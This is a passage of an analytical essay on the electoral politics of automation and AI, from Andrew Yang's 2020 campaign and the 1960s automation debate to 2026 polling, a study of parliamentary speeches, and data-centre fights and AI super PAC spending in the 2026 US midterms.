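At the Democratic debate in Westerville, Ohio, in October 2019, a moderator said that automation might eliminate about a quarter of American jobs within ten years, and reminded Elizabeth Warren that she had said blaming automation for job losses made a good story but wasn't really true. Warren answered that "the principal reason has been bad trade policy", and blamed giant corporations with no loyalty to America. Andrew Yang replied that Americans could see the self-service kiosks and the closed shops on their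 main streets. Two days later the economist Paul Krugman wrote in *The New York Times* that Yang was offering "an inadequate solution to an imaginary problem".

Warren was closer to right about the factory jobs lost since 2000 than Yang's figure suggests, though she overstated the role of trade agreements. Her explanation also suited a campaign better, because she blamed a culprit a president could fight and her party had been giving the same explanation for years. Yang blamed automation, which offered no such culprit, and the party did not agree that the danger existed.

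Andrew Yang raised $16.5 million in the last three months of 2019 and stayed in the race longer than several senators and governors, including Kamala Harris. In the Iowa caucuses he was the first choice of about 5% of caucusgoers. Candidates generally needed 15% in a precinct to stay in contention there, so most of his supporters had to switch to another candidate or go home, which left him with 1%. He won 2.8% in the New Hampshire primary on 11 February 2020 and withdrew that night.

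### Issue, remedy or candidate

Yang's proposed dividend does not seem to have hurt him among Democratic primary voters. A Pew survey in August 2020 found that 54% of Americans opposed a basic income of $1,000 a month and 45% favoured it, but about two-thirds of Democrats were in favour. The proposal would have been a greater liability in a general election. Krugman objected that $12,000 a year falls far short of what a decent job pays, so the dividend did not really address the danger Yang described, and people could support it without believing in that danger.

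In March 2020, six weeks after Andrew Yang withdrew from the presidential race, Congress voted to send most adults $1,200 because of the pandemic. The Senate passed the law 96 to 0. Politicians who had ignored cash payments as a way to prepare for future harm from automation quickly approved them when people needed immediate relief.

Yang's qualities as a candidate both hurt and helped his campaign. He had never held office, and about six in ten Iowa caucus-goers said they cared more about finding someone who could beat Trump than about agreeing on the issues. But he was good at getting attention, and other unknown candidates without his message did worse. He was famous by the time he ran for mayor of New York in 2021, and he led the early polls but finished fourth. He campaigned mostly on reopening the city, so his message about automation cannot explain that defeat.

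The issue itself was probably the largest obstacle to Andrew Yang's presidential campaign, mainly because of the timing. Yang was asking people to vote about a shortage of jobs when unemployment was close to its lowest in fifty years, at 3.6% in October 2019. Voters in the Iowa entrance poll could choose only from health care, climate change, income inequality and foreign policy, so supporters who cared about automation could not say so. Jay Inslee, a sitting governor, built his campaign on climate change, which Democratic voters ranked near the top of their concerns, but he left the race in August 2019 without rising above about 1%. A single cause seems to be a poor basis for a presidential campaign even when the party's voters care about it, because rivals can hold much the same position and talk about other things too.

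Two years earlier, in January 2017, Benoît Hamon had won the French Socialist Party's presidential primary with a similar programme, which included a basic income and a tax on robots. He took 6.4% of the vote in the election. The Socialists were finishing a very unpopular term in government, and many of their voters had already left for Emmanuel Macron or the left-winger Jean-Luc Mélenchon, so his result is little evidence of how voters viewed his policies on automation. His primary win does show that such a programme can win over a party's committed members.

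### The automation scare of the 1960s

Automation was once an ordinary subject for an American presidential candidate. In June 1960 John F. Kennedy told a union convention in Michigan that it promised new prosperity but also carried the "dark menace of industrial dislocation". As president, he said in 1962 that the major domestic challenge of the decade was to keep everyone employed while automation replaced men, and that year he signed a law to retrain workers. Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on automation in 1964.

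Kennedy had an advantage over Yang, since unemployment averaged 6.7% in 1961. People already knew that jobs were scarce, so he only had to connect the problem with machines. That connection was also the weak point in his argument. Congress cut taxes in 1964, spending on the Vietnam War rose, and by 1966 unemployment was down to 3.8%. The commission reported that year that slow growth in demand, more than any acceleration in technology, had caused the high unemployment of the preceding decade.

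In 1966, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress recommended public jobs for people who could not find work and a guaranteed minimum income for families. Richard Nixon proposed a version of the guaranteed income in 1969. The House passed it but the Senate did not, and by then Congress was debating welfare and hardly mentioned automation.

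## Public worry about AI and the parties' positions on it

Fear of machines had faded from American presidential politics by the late 1960s. It has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), and it now extends beyond jobs to the possibility that advanced AI might escape human control. In 2026 polls on AI, as in polls on climate change, most people say they are worried, but very few put the subject first when they vote. Democrats have a long-established reputation on climate, but most Americans decline to say which party would do better on AI when pollsters give them that option.

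### How worried people are

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported these figures from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

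In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), 63% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, and 14% were more excited than concerned. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that in April most registered voters preferred stricter rules on AI, even when the question mentioned the possibility of falling behind China. Fear for one's own job is less common, but *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27%.

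The level of worry depends heavily on the question. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 44% of Americans were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about the "future development" of AI, while 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about its long-term impact on "society as a whole". People may reasonably expect the technology to improve and society to suffer from it. The answers about jobs are harder to reconcile. In March, 56% said they were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, while 52% were concerned about losing a job in the next year for any reason. Anyone with the narrower fear should also have the broader one, so naming AI as the cause must have raised some people's concern.

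### Where AI ranks

Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, also produced the much-quoted ranking of AI as 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. The firm also reported that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. News reports spread the ranking in April, but the firm's slides were circulating by mid-March, and the surveys cited elsewhere in them ran from December 2025 to 11 March 2026. The ranking therefore predates the public calls by AI company leaders in September for a slowdown.

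Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, abortion and petrol prices as a public concern. Its lead over petrol prices probably did not last. Daniller and colleagues found that the share of Americans very concerned about petrol prices rose from 34% in January to 56% in July, after the United States took military action against Iran.

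AI ranks lower in answers to open questions than a list of 39 issues might suggest. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), conducted in April, 29% named the economy as the most important political issue and 12% named Iran. The pollster reported categories as small as 1%, such as climate, but had none for AI, so any mentions of it must have gone into a broader group such as "social" or "other". In July, Daniller and colleagues asked adults which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates discuss, and 2% named technology or AI. Other respondents chose from a list of five issues that did not include AI.

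The same July survey found that 49% of Americans were "very concerned" about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 54% for electricity prices and 44% for people being unable to find work. Surveys on climate change show the same difference between ratings and open questions.

Politicians' staff seem to have reached a similar view. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional aides could each name three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms, and 6% named AI or data centres, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican aides hardly differed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found at the end of September that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, but such stated preferences predict votes as poorly on AI as they do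 on global warming.

### Which party voters trust

Pollsters asked Americans about the parties and AI at least six times between June and September 2026, and the results seem to contradict one another. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) found the parties level. Daniller and colleagues found slightly more agreement with the Republicans, while Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported slightly more trust in the Democrats. In September a *New York Times*/Siena poll found Republicans ahead by two points (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead by 13.

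| Poll, 2026 | Respondents | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June | Adult citizens | 17% | 17% | 66% |
| Pew, July | Adults | 21% | 24% | 55% |
| *New York Times*/Siena, September | Voters | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, September | Adults | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 29% |

The polls disagree mostly because some offered answers other than the two parties and others did not, as the last column shows. YouGov offered "both about the same" and "not sure", and about a third of respondents chose each. Pew offered "don't agree with either party", which 51% chose. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when a voter volunteered it. Few people do that when an interviewer has just named two parties,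 so many more picked one. The *New York Times*/Siena result appears to come from a similar question. Registered voters are also more partisan than adults in general, which makes them more likely to pick a party.

People who have to choose between the parties on a subject they know little about probably pick the one they like better. Suppose the 56% in the AP-NORC poll who named neither party had to pick one, and split roughly as Quinnipiac's voters did on who should control the House, 51% for the Democrats and 39% for the Republicans. The Democrats would rise from 23% to about 52% on AI and the Republicans from 21% to about 43%, widening the Democrats' lead from two points to about nine, although nobody had formed a new opinion about AI. In Quinnipiac's actual results, the Democrats' 13-point lead on AI was almost the same as their 12-point lead in the race for the House.

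Wording cannot explain the whole gap between the polls, though. The *New York Times*/Siena and Quinnipiac leads are 15 points apart, and even if each poll had only about a thousand voters, chance would account for a gap of about eight points, or perhaps ten after weighting. The polls also differ on how AI compares with other issues. In the *New York Times*/Siena poll, AI was the only issue on which Republicans led, while Democrats led by 7 points on the economy and 10 on the deficit. In Quinnipiac's, it was one of the Democrats' better issues. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on a survey taken between those two polls, gave the Democrats a "significant advantage". Perhaps Republicans did unusually well in one sample. Such a large difference between two reputable firms' polls in the same month suggests that many of the answers are guesses.

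Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, surveyed 3,000 midterm voters for *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) and found that they sided with the progressive position on AI over the conservative one by double digits. Voters can agree with a position without knowing which party holds it or believing that the party would act on it.

Fewer people named a party on AI than on any of the other 27 subjects in YouGov's survey. Even on the investigation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, half named one. Democrats led by 42% to 18% on scientific research, which is close to AI, but that reputation has not carried over. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten thought neither was. By Petrocik's standard, neither party owns the issue, because many of each party's own supporters do not think their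 party cares more about it or handles it better.

President Trump's rating on AI may matter more to voters than either party's reputation on it. Labow reports that 31% approve of his handling of AI, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapprove. His overall approval in Pew's July survey was 34%, so people may again be mostly giving their general opinion of him. But an opposition party can blame a president for a problem without having a reputation on it, as challengers do with recessions.

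### Signs of sorting by party

Republicans and Democrats have begun to differ on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Both are majorities, and the 22-point gap is much smaller than the 56-point gap on whether the federal government should do more about climate change. The parties barely differed on the importance of keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. But people also connected AI to arguments their parties were already having, with more Republicans stressing competition with other countries and more Democrats stressing harm to the environment.

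Harris and Trump voters also both favour limits on AI companies, though Harris voters do so by a wider margin. Blue Rose asked whether tech companies should face limits on their AI profits and pay for the jobs AI eliminates, or be free to profit as much as the market allows. Harris voters chose limits by 64% to 18%, and Trump voters by 46% to 30%. Asked whether the government should put displaced workers or American tech companies first, half of Trump voters chose the workers. The wording favoured that answer, because the alternative described companies profiting "while eliminating jobs in the US".

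Trust in the parties on AI also varies by age and sex. Rothschild reports that voters under 30 trusted Democrats more by 32 points, while those aged 45 to 64 trusted Republicans more by 15. Men preferred Republicans by 14 points and women preferred Democrats by 6. These groups already lean that way on most subjects, so the figures do not show that AI changed their preferences.

Whether the gap widens will depend partly on what politicians tell their supporters. Merkley and Stecula's work on climate change suggests that Republicans grew more sceptical as Democratic leaders talked more about it. On AI, the clearest signal has come from Trump. He opposes slowing development because he fears that China would gain, and in September he attacked people who warn of catastrophe as "doomers". If Republican voters follow him, the 54% should fall. Some may not, because they heard the same warnings from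 the heads of AI companies, who are harder to dismiss as Democratic activists.

### Speeches in 33 parliaments

American polls cannot show whether parties elsewhere have taken clearer positions. Chueri and Törnberg looked for such positions in the records of 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore. Their collection contains 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026, mostly from lower houses and excluding procedural remarks. They included a country if they could recover its records speech by speech, so the parliaments are varied but not a representative sample of the world's.

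They first used word lists in many languages to pick out 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, automation or algorithms. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify which of these dealt with work, giving it each speech in the original language without information about the speaker's party. This left 5,317 speeches, of which 3,076 linked the technology directly to matters such as jobs, wages, skills or supervision. The others made a looser connection, for instance through productivity.

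The model also labelled what each speaker thought AI meant for work, a threat or an opportunity, and what he or she proposed to do. It sorted proposals into four groups:

- Enablement and investment, such as subsidies, infrastructure and help for firms that adopt AI.
- Regulation and restriction, such as bans, limits on surveillance, taxes on robots and a say for workers in how employers use AI.
- Training.
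- Compensation, such as unemployment insurance, shorter working hours or a basic income.

A speech could mention both a threat and an opportunity, and could contain two kinds of proposal. To check the model, the lead human coder read 538 speeches and agreed with it on whether they concerned AI and work in 97.8% of cases. A second coder read 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty and agreed on 85.8%. In the main check, the labels on proposals scored 0.878 on a measure that counts both missed and wrongly added labels, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good enough for comparing broad groups of parties, but less so for a single small party with few speeches.

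Speeches about AI and work are rare but becoming more common. They rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to just under 0.6% in early 2026, and made up one speech in 285 over the whole period. The yearly figures come from multiplying two shares. Speeches about AI, identified using word lists, rose from 1.06% to 1.70% of all speeches, and the share of those that were about work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%.

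### Which parties want restriction

Of all the proposals members linked to AI and work, 55.2% were for enablement and investment, 21.8% for regulation and restriction, 20.6% for training and 2.3% for compensation. Chueri and Törnberg conclude that the conflict is about whether governments should speed up the technology or govern it, whereas earlier research on automation had mostly expected a conflict over how to compensate those who lose out.

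To compare types of party, they estimated the probability p that a speech contained a given label:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + year effect + party-family effect + country effect + individual party effect

The model estimates differences between party families, such as greens and conservatives, while accounting for national tendencies toward pessimism or optimism and for unusual individual parties. It treats country and party effects as variations around an average, so a party with only a few speeches has little influence on the result.

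Party families talked about AI and work to a similar extent but differed in what they said. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view presented AI as a threat to work, and the radical left was the only family whose main proposal was regulation and restriction. Greens leaned towards seeing a threat but divided evenly between regulation and enablement. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally, and on balance favoured adoption. Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right all mentioned opportunity in 80 to 86% of their speeches with a clear view. The radical right emphasised opportunity even though robots seem to have helped it win votes.

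The 21.8% of proposals classed as regulation may overstate support for restraining AI. In a more exploratory analysis, Chueri and Törnberg sorted these proposals by topic. Copyright and protection for artists and the media made up 36.1%, safeguards for jobs 27.2%, rules compatible with innovation 23.7%, and human oversight and limits on management by algorithm 13.0%. By that count, only about 9% of all proposals would directly protect jobs or restrain how employers use AI on their staff.

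Members of governing parties were more inclined to present AI as an opportunity and to favour enablement, while opposition members were more inclined to see threats and want rules. The comparison accounts for party family, country and year, and the differences were smaller than those between party families. It cannot show that winning office changes a party's position. A better test would follow the same party into government and out again, but the speeches cover only three and a half years, so this is possible in only a few countries.

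Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation is rare because AI has not yet produced a large, recognisable group of losers. American voters may not want much of it either. When Blue Rose asked what the government should do about jobs lost to AI, 54% put creating good jobs first and 17% chose direct income support. This suggests that reviving Andrew Yang's dividend could be unpopular, and that the parliaments' silence on compensation is weak evidence that they are ignoring the public.

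### What a study of work leaves out

These results exclude nearly three-quarters of the speeches found using the word lists, because those speeches were not about work. Some had little to do with AI, and others presumably dealt with defence, faked videos, children's safety or the risk of losing control of advanced systems. The study therefore shows which parties want to restrict AI in the workplace, but not which want to restrict it because it might be dangerous.

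Views on everyday uses of AI need not match views on its gravest risks. A conservative who welcomes AI in factories might still want the government to test the most powerful models before companies release them, and a left-wing critic of surveillance at work may regard talk of losing control as a distraction. American opinion offers some support for this distinction, since Republicans worry less than Democrats about the pace of AI but are equally attached to human control. If the distinction holds, the left-right divide in the parliaments is a poor guide to how parties will line up on the gravest risks.

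The study is also limited to speeches, which can differ from votes. Its data stop in April 2026, before much of that year's argument about safety. Its party families suit Europe better than the United States, where a single party may span three or four of them.

### Why both American parties are divided

The Republican coalition includes technology investors, who want few rules, and working-class and religious voters, many of whom distrust technology companies. Swartz notes that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the president's former AI adviser David Sacks have all argued that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Republicans including Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley objected, partly to protect children and creative workers and partly to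 defend states' rights, and in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Trump revived the effort that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Democratic politicians disagree mainly about the remedy. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order made companies building the most powerful models share safety test results with the government, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed a state bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Democratic leader, also opposed the bill. Newsom signed a milder law in 2025 that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans. On the party's left, Bernie Sanders released a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American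 jobs in a decade. He and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres, according to Chueri and Törnberg. Building unions want the work that data centres bring, and several Democratic governors have competed to attract them.

AP-NORC found Republican voters split almost evenly on whether AI is moving too fast, so any clear position on pace would disappoint close to half of them. Three-quarters of Democratic voters think it is, which gives their leaders more freedom to campaign against the pace, but Democrats disagree about whether to tax the companies, test their models or stop them building.

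A party in either position gains most by talking about the parts of the subject that unite its supporters. For Republicans these are competition with China and the protection of children, and for Democrats they are jobs and corporate profits. Democrats have a further reason in research by Blue Rose, which tested more than a thousand videos on survey respondents between January 2025 and March 2026 and found that populist messages about AI raised support for the party more than messages on other topics. One script promised that anyone who lost a job to AI would get a new one and keep an income of up to $250,000. Such tests measure a reaction minutes after a single video, with no opponent asking what the guarantee would cost, and Blue Rose's clients have an interest in the results. Even so, the finding makes it likely that Democrats will attack AI companies well before they agree on how to regulate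 them.

The divisions also make alliances across the parties more likely. In 2025 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal programme to test advanced models before release, though neither party's leadership has adopted the proposal. Such rules could pass with votes from both parties, but they would then hardly affect elections, as with ozone.

If a party unites around a position on AI, the issue will start to matter in elections, which could weaken the broad agreement on human control. Democrats are closer to uniting because their voters already agree on the pace of AI development and because they can blame a Republican president for whatever goes wrong. Chueri and Törnberg's comparison of governments and oppositions suggests this advantage could be temporary. A Democratic president elected in 2028 would have to answer for jobs and investment that depended on AI companies,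 and Republicans in opposition would be freer to turn against those companies.

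## AI in the 2026 American midterm elections

When Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, neither party had a lasting reputation for handling AI better than the other. Campaigns still spent heavily on one part of the subject, the data centres where companies train and run AI systems. Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* that $173 million was spent on advertisements about data centres during the general election, almost all of them hostile. The possibility that advanced AI might escape human control got far less attention.

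### How much AI counted

PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about 4 in 10 voters considered the economy the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. Immigration and health care drew about 1 in 10 each, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

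These results appear to come from a single survey of about 80,000 voters. EconoTimes reports that the research firm SSRS ran the poll for the Associated Press and the main television networks, including CBS and NBC. The answers differ because voters picked a single top issue in one question and said how much each of several subjects had mattered in the other.

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports NBC figures in which 56% of voters called AI data centres a crucial or major factor, including 23% who called them crucial. Larger majorities said the same of government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). About half of voters called the cost of living crucial, about twice the share for data centres.

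Both results can easily be true of the same person. A woman who blames the data centre outside town for her higher electricity bill may name the economy as the country's top issue and still call data centres a major factor in her vote. In the loss formula from the start of this account, she gives the economy a large weight and data centres a smaller one, but the smaller weight matters if the candidates differ on data centres.

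The exit poll's 56% is probably too high, though, as such ratings usually are. In late October, the pollster TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters in a poll that OpenAI paid for. It asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. If the 56% were inflated in the same proportion, the true figure would be about 32%. This estimate is rough because the two polls used different scales. The second wording may also miss some real influence, since tired respondents can end the subject by saying no.

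OpenAI would presumably prefer a low number, but other polls also found that few people put data centres first. In the TrueDot survey, 3% named them as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published in Reason, a libertarian magazine that likes data centres, cites an October NBC poll that also found 3%, but argues that nobody would have named them in 2024. That is a fair point about the trend, but 3% is still close to the share that named climate change in the polls described earlier.

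### Why data centres carried the issue

Earlier campaigns struggled to make automation a political issue, partly because its harm was hard to see. A data centre, by contrast, has a particular site that neighbours can visit, its application often names a company, and a council has to vote on it.

They also expect it to cost them money. In a University of Houston poll that Lundry cites, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. When TrueDot asked what worried people most about data centres, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% said harms from AI, 15% said strain on the grid and 13% said water use. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact in September, up from 41% a year earlier.

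The remedy is simple because a town can refuse to host a data center. Kingdon thought that a problem needed a workable solution before politicians would act on it, and refusal requires no engineering and no tax. The town does give up jobs, investment and property tax revenue, but most residents would never trace those gains to the data center, while they would notice the noise of its cooling fans.

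Opposition to data centres grows the closer they are to voters' homes. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Across the country, 63% of voters did not want an AI data centre nearby and 13% did, according to a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

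The same poll makes it hard to treat this as a judgement on AI. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55% wanted companies to go on developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. But 40% opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 29% were in favour. People can support a technology but oppose having its facilities nearby, as many Ontarians did with wind power. Some voters here also resented having no say. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities themselves.

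### What was on the local ballots

Voters in ten states decided dozens of local data center measures on election day, and the side that wanted restrictions won nearly all of them, mostly by a wide margin. Lundry, who built a website to track the measures, counts 46 wins out of 47, with a median result of about 77%. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 40 out of 41, the widely reported figure. Both counts include 21 measures in Ohio, so the six that Trapnell leaves out were in other states. Reason also counts 41 measures but reports two losses.

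The measures were quite different from one another. Lundry sorts them as follows.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a set size or power use | 14 | 71% |
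| General planning rule that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| Condition on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

After the council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland for data centres, residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. About 80% of voters chose to overturn them, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, also in Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. In Lundry's count, the restricting side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where roughly three-quarters of the 430 people who voted rejected a proposed rule that would have required an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The rule did not mention data centres. The restricting side averaged 76% on measures that mentioned data centres and 64% on those that did not.

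These towns are not representative of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when residents are angry enough to collect signatures or a council is worried enough to ask. About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures combined, around a sixteenth of the number who voted in Georgia's Senate race. The exit poll is better evidence about everyone else. In it, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 62% of Republicans.

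The measures also regulated land use, settling whether a company could build in Piqua or Alhambra. A company refused in one town can look for another. None of the types of measure in the table would change how a company tests its models or what it may train them to do.

### Who paid for the advertisements

Both parties attacked data centres at first. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that from January to August campaigns and outside groups spent over $22 million on ads mentioning data centres in support of Republican candidates and over $21 million in support of Democrats. The two sides made largely the same complaints, about tax breaks and power bills. Democrats then spent far more, accounting for $140 million of the $173 million that Otterbein and Thompson report for the general election, compared with $28 million for Republicans. When they asked AdImpact, which tracks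 the spending, it could not identify a single commercial making an openly positive case for data centres.

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) gives a much lower figure, $60 million, for ads on "tech accountability" and AI in more than 130 races, even though its subject is wider than data centres. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules for technology companies, worked without AdImpact's data and warned that it had probably missed some ads. AdImpact's total also seems to include state legislative races, one of which, in the Philadelphia suburbs, had over $4 million of data-centre ads. AdImpact's figure is probably closer to the truth, although it may include the full cost of commercials that mention data centres in only one sentence.

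More than half the money went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing. The Democratic Senate candidate, Sherrod Brown, called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and won. In August, a Republican campaign memo had reportedly described data centres as an anchor around Husted's neck.

Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long Republican, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, wanted to end the state's sales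 tax exemption for data centres, which one research group expects to cost about $3.3 billion.

### Two super PAC networks

AI companies and investors funded super PACs on both sides of the debate over regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

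Published totals for this spending differ because they cover different things. The $250 million in the headline of White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, combines the AI and cryptocurrency industries. Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of it, which leaves about $80 million for AI. This agrees with the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats that Stan takes from White's tracker. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, but the difference of roughly $80 million cannot all be part of the $79 million, which also includes about $15 million that Public First spent on one New York primary. Some of the difference might be staff costs, spending on state races or pledges that donors never paid.

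### New York's 12th district

The 12th district covers much of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the June primary effectively chose its next representative. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This gave a network that wants to override state AI laws an obvious reason to make an example of him.

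Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Their combined spending on this contest between members of the same party was over a quarter of the AI money that White's tracker recorded in the whole election. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost. One reading is that the industry beat a regulator, and that other state legislators will notice. But the rival network spent nearly twice as much supporting him, so Leading the Future cannot have won simply by outspending the other side. Some of the attack ads targeted his earlier job at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, which had little to do with his AI law.

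Another reading is that the industry wasted its money, because the winner holds much the same views. A supporter of AI regulation could vote for either of them. The issue failed Meier and Campbell's first condition for deciding a vote because the leading candidates did not take clearly different positions on it. Lasher also had ordinary advantages, since he had worked for Jerrold Nadler, the congressman retiring from the seat, and had his support.

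The result is therefore weak evidence that voters punish or reward a candidate for wanting to regulate AI. It resembles Carrick Flynn's defeat in Oregon, where donors worried about a catastrophe also spent millions on a candidate whose main rival would probably have voted the same way. If the industry's spending worked as a threat, fewer state legislators in competitive districts are likely to sponsor or co-sponsor bills like the RAISE Act in their next sessions.

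### South Carolina and the safe seats

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on seats where its candidate was almost certain to win. The most it spent in a competitive race was in support of the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" in ads. White puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) at $4.5 million, and Stan at $4.8 million. The estimates came out over two days, each higher than the one before, so late filings may explain the gap.

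Backing candidates in safe seats makes a super PAC look powerful. The clearest example in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) is Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, whose spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56%. Some lawmakers may take the overall record as evidence of power.

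White found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election, and that $74.7 million had gone to the losing side. Most of that, more than $64 million, was crypto money spent against Brown in Ohio. The table lists the main competitive Senate and House races in which White records AI money.

| Race | AI group and what it paid for | Result for the Republican |
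|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, at least $4.1 million for Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Rogers | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Collins | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Marques in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Evans | Lost |
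| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her later | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Ricketts in the primary | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Public First had itself backed a Republican who lost in Alabama, and its success in Colorado came from opposing a Republican. A candidate's party would have predicted these results better than which AI group spent money on the race.

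### A swing against the president's party

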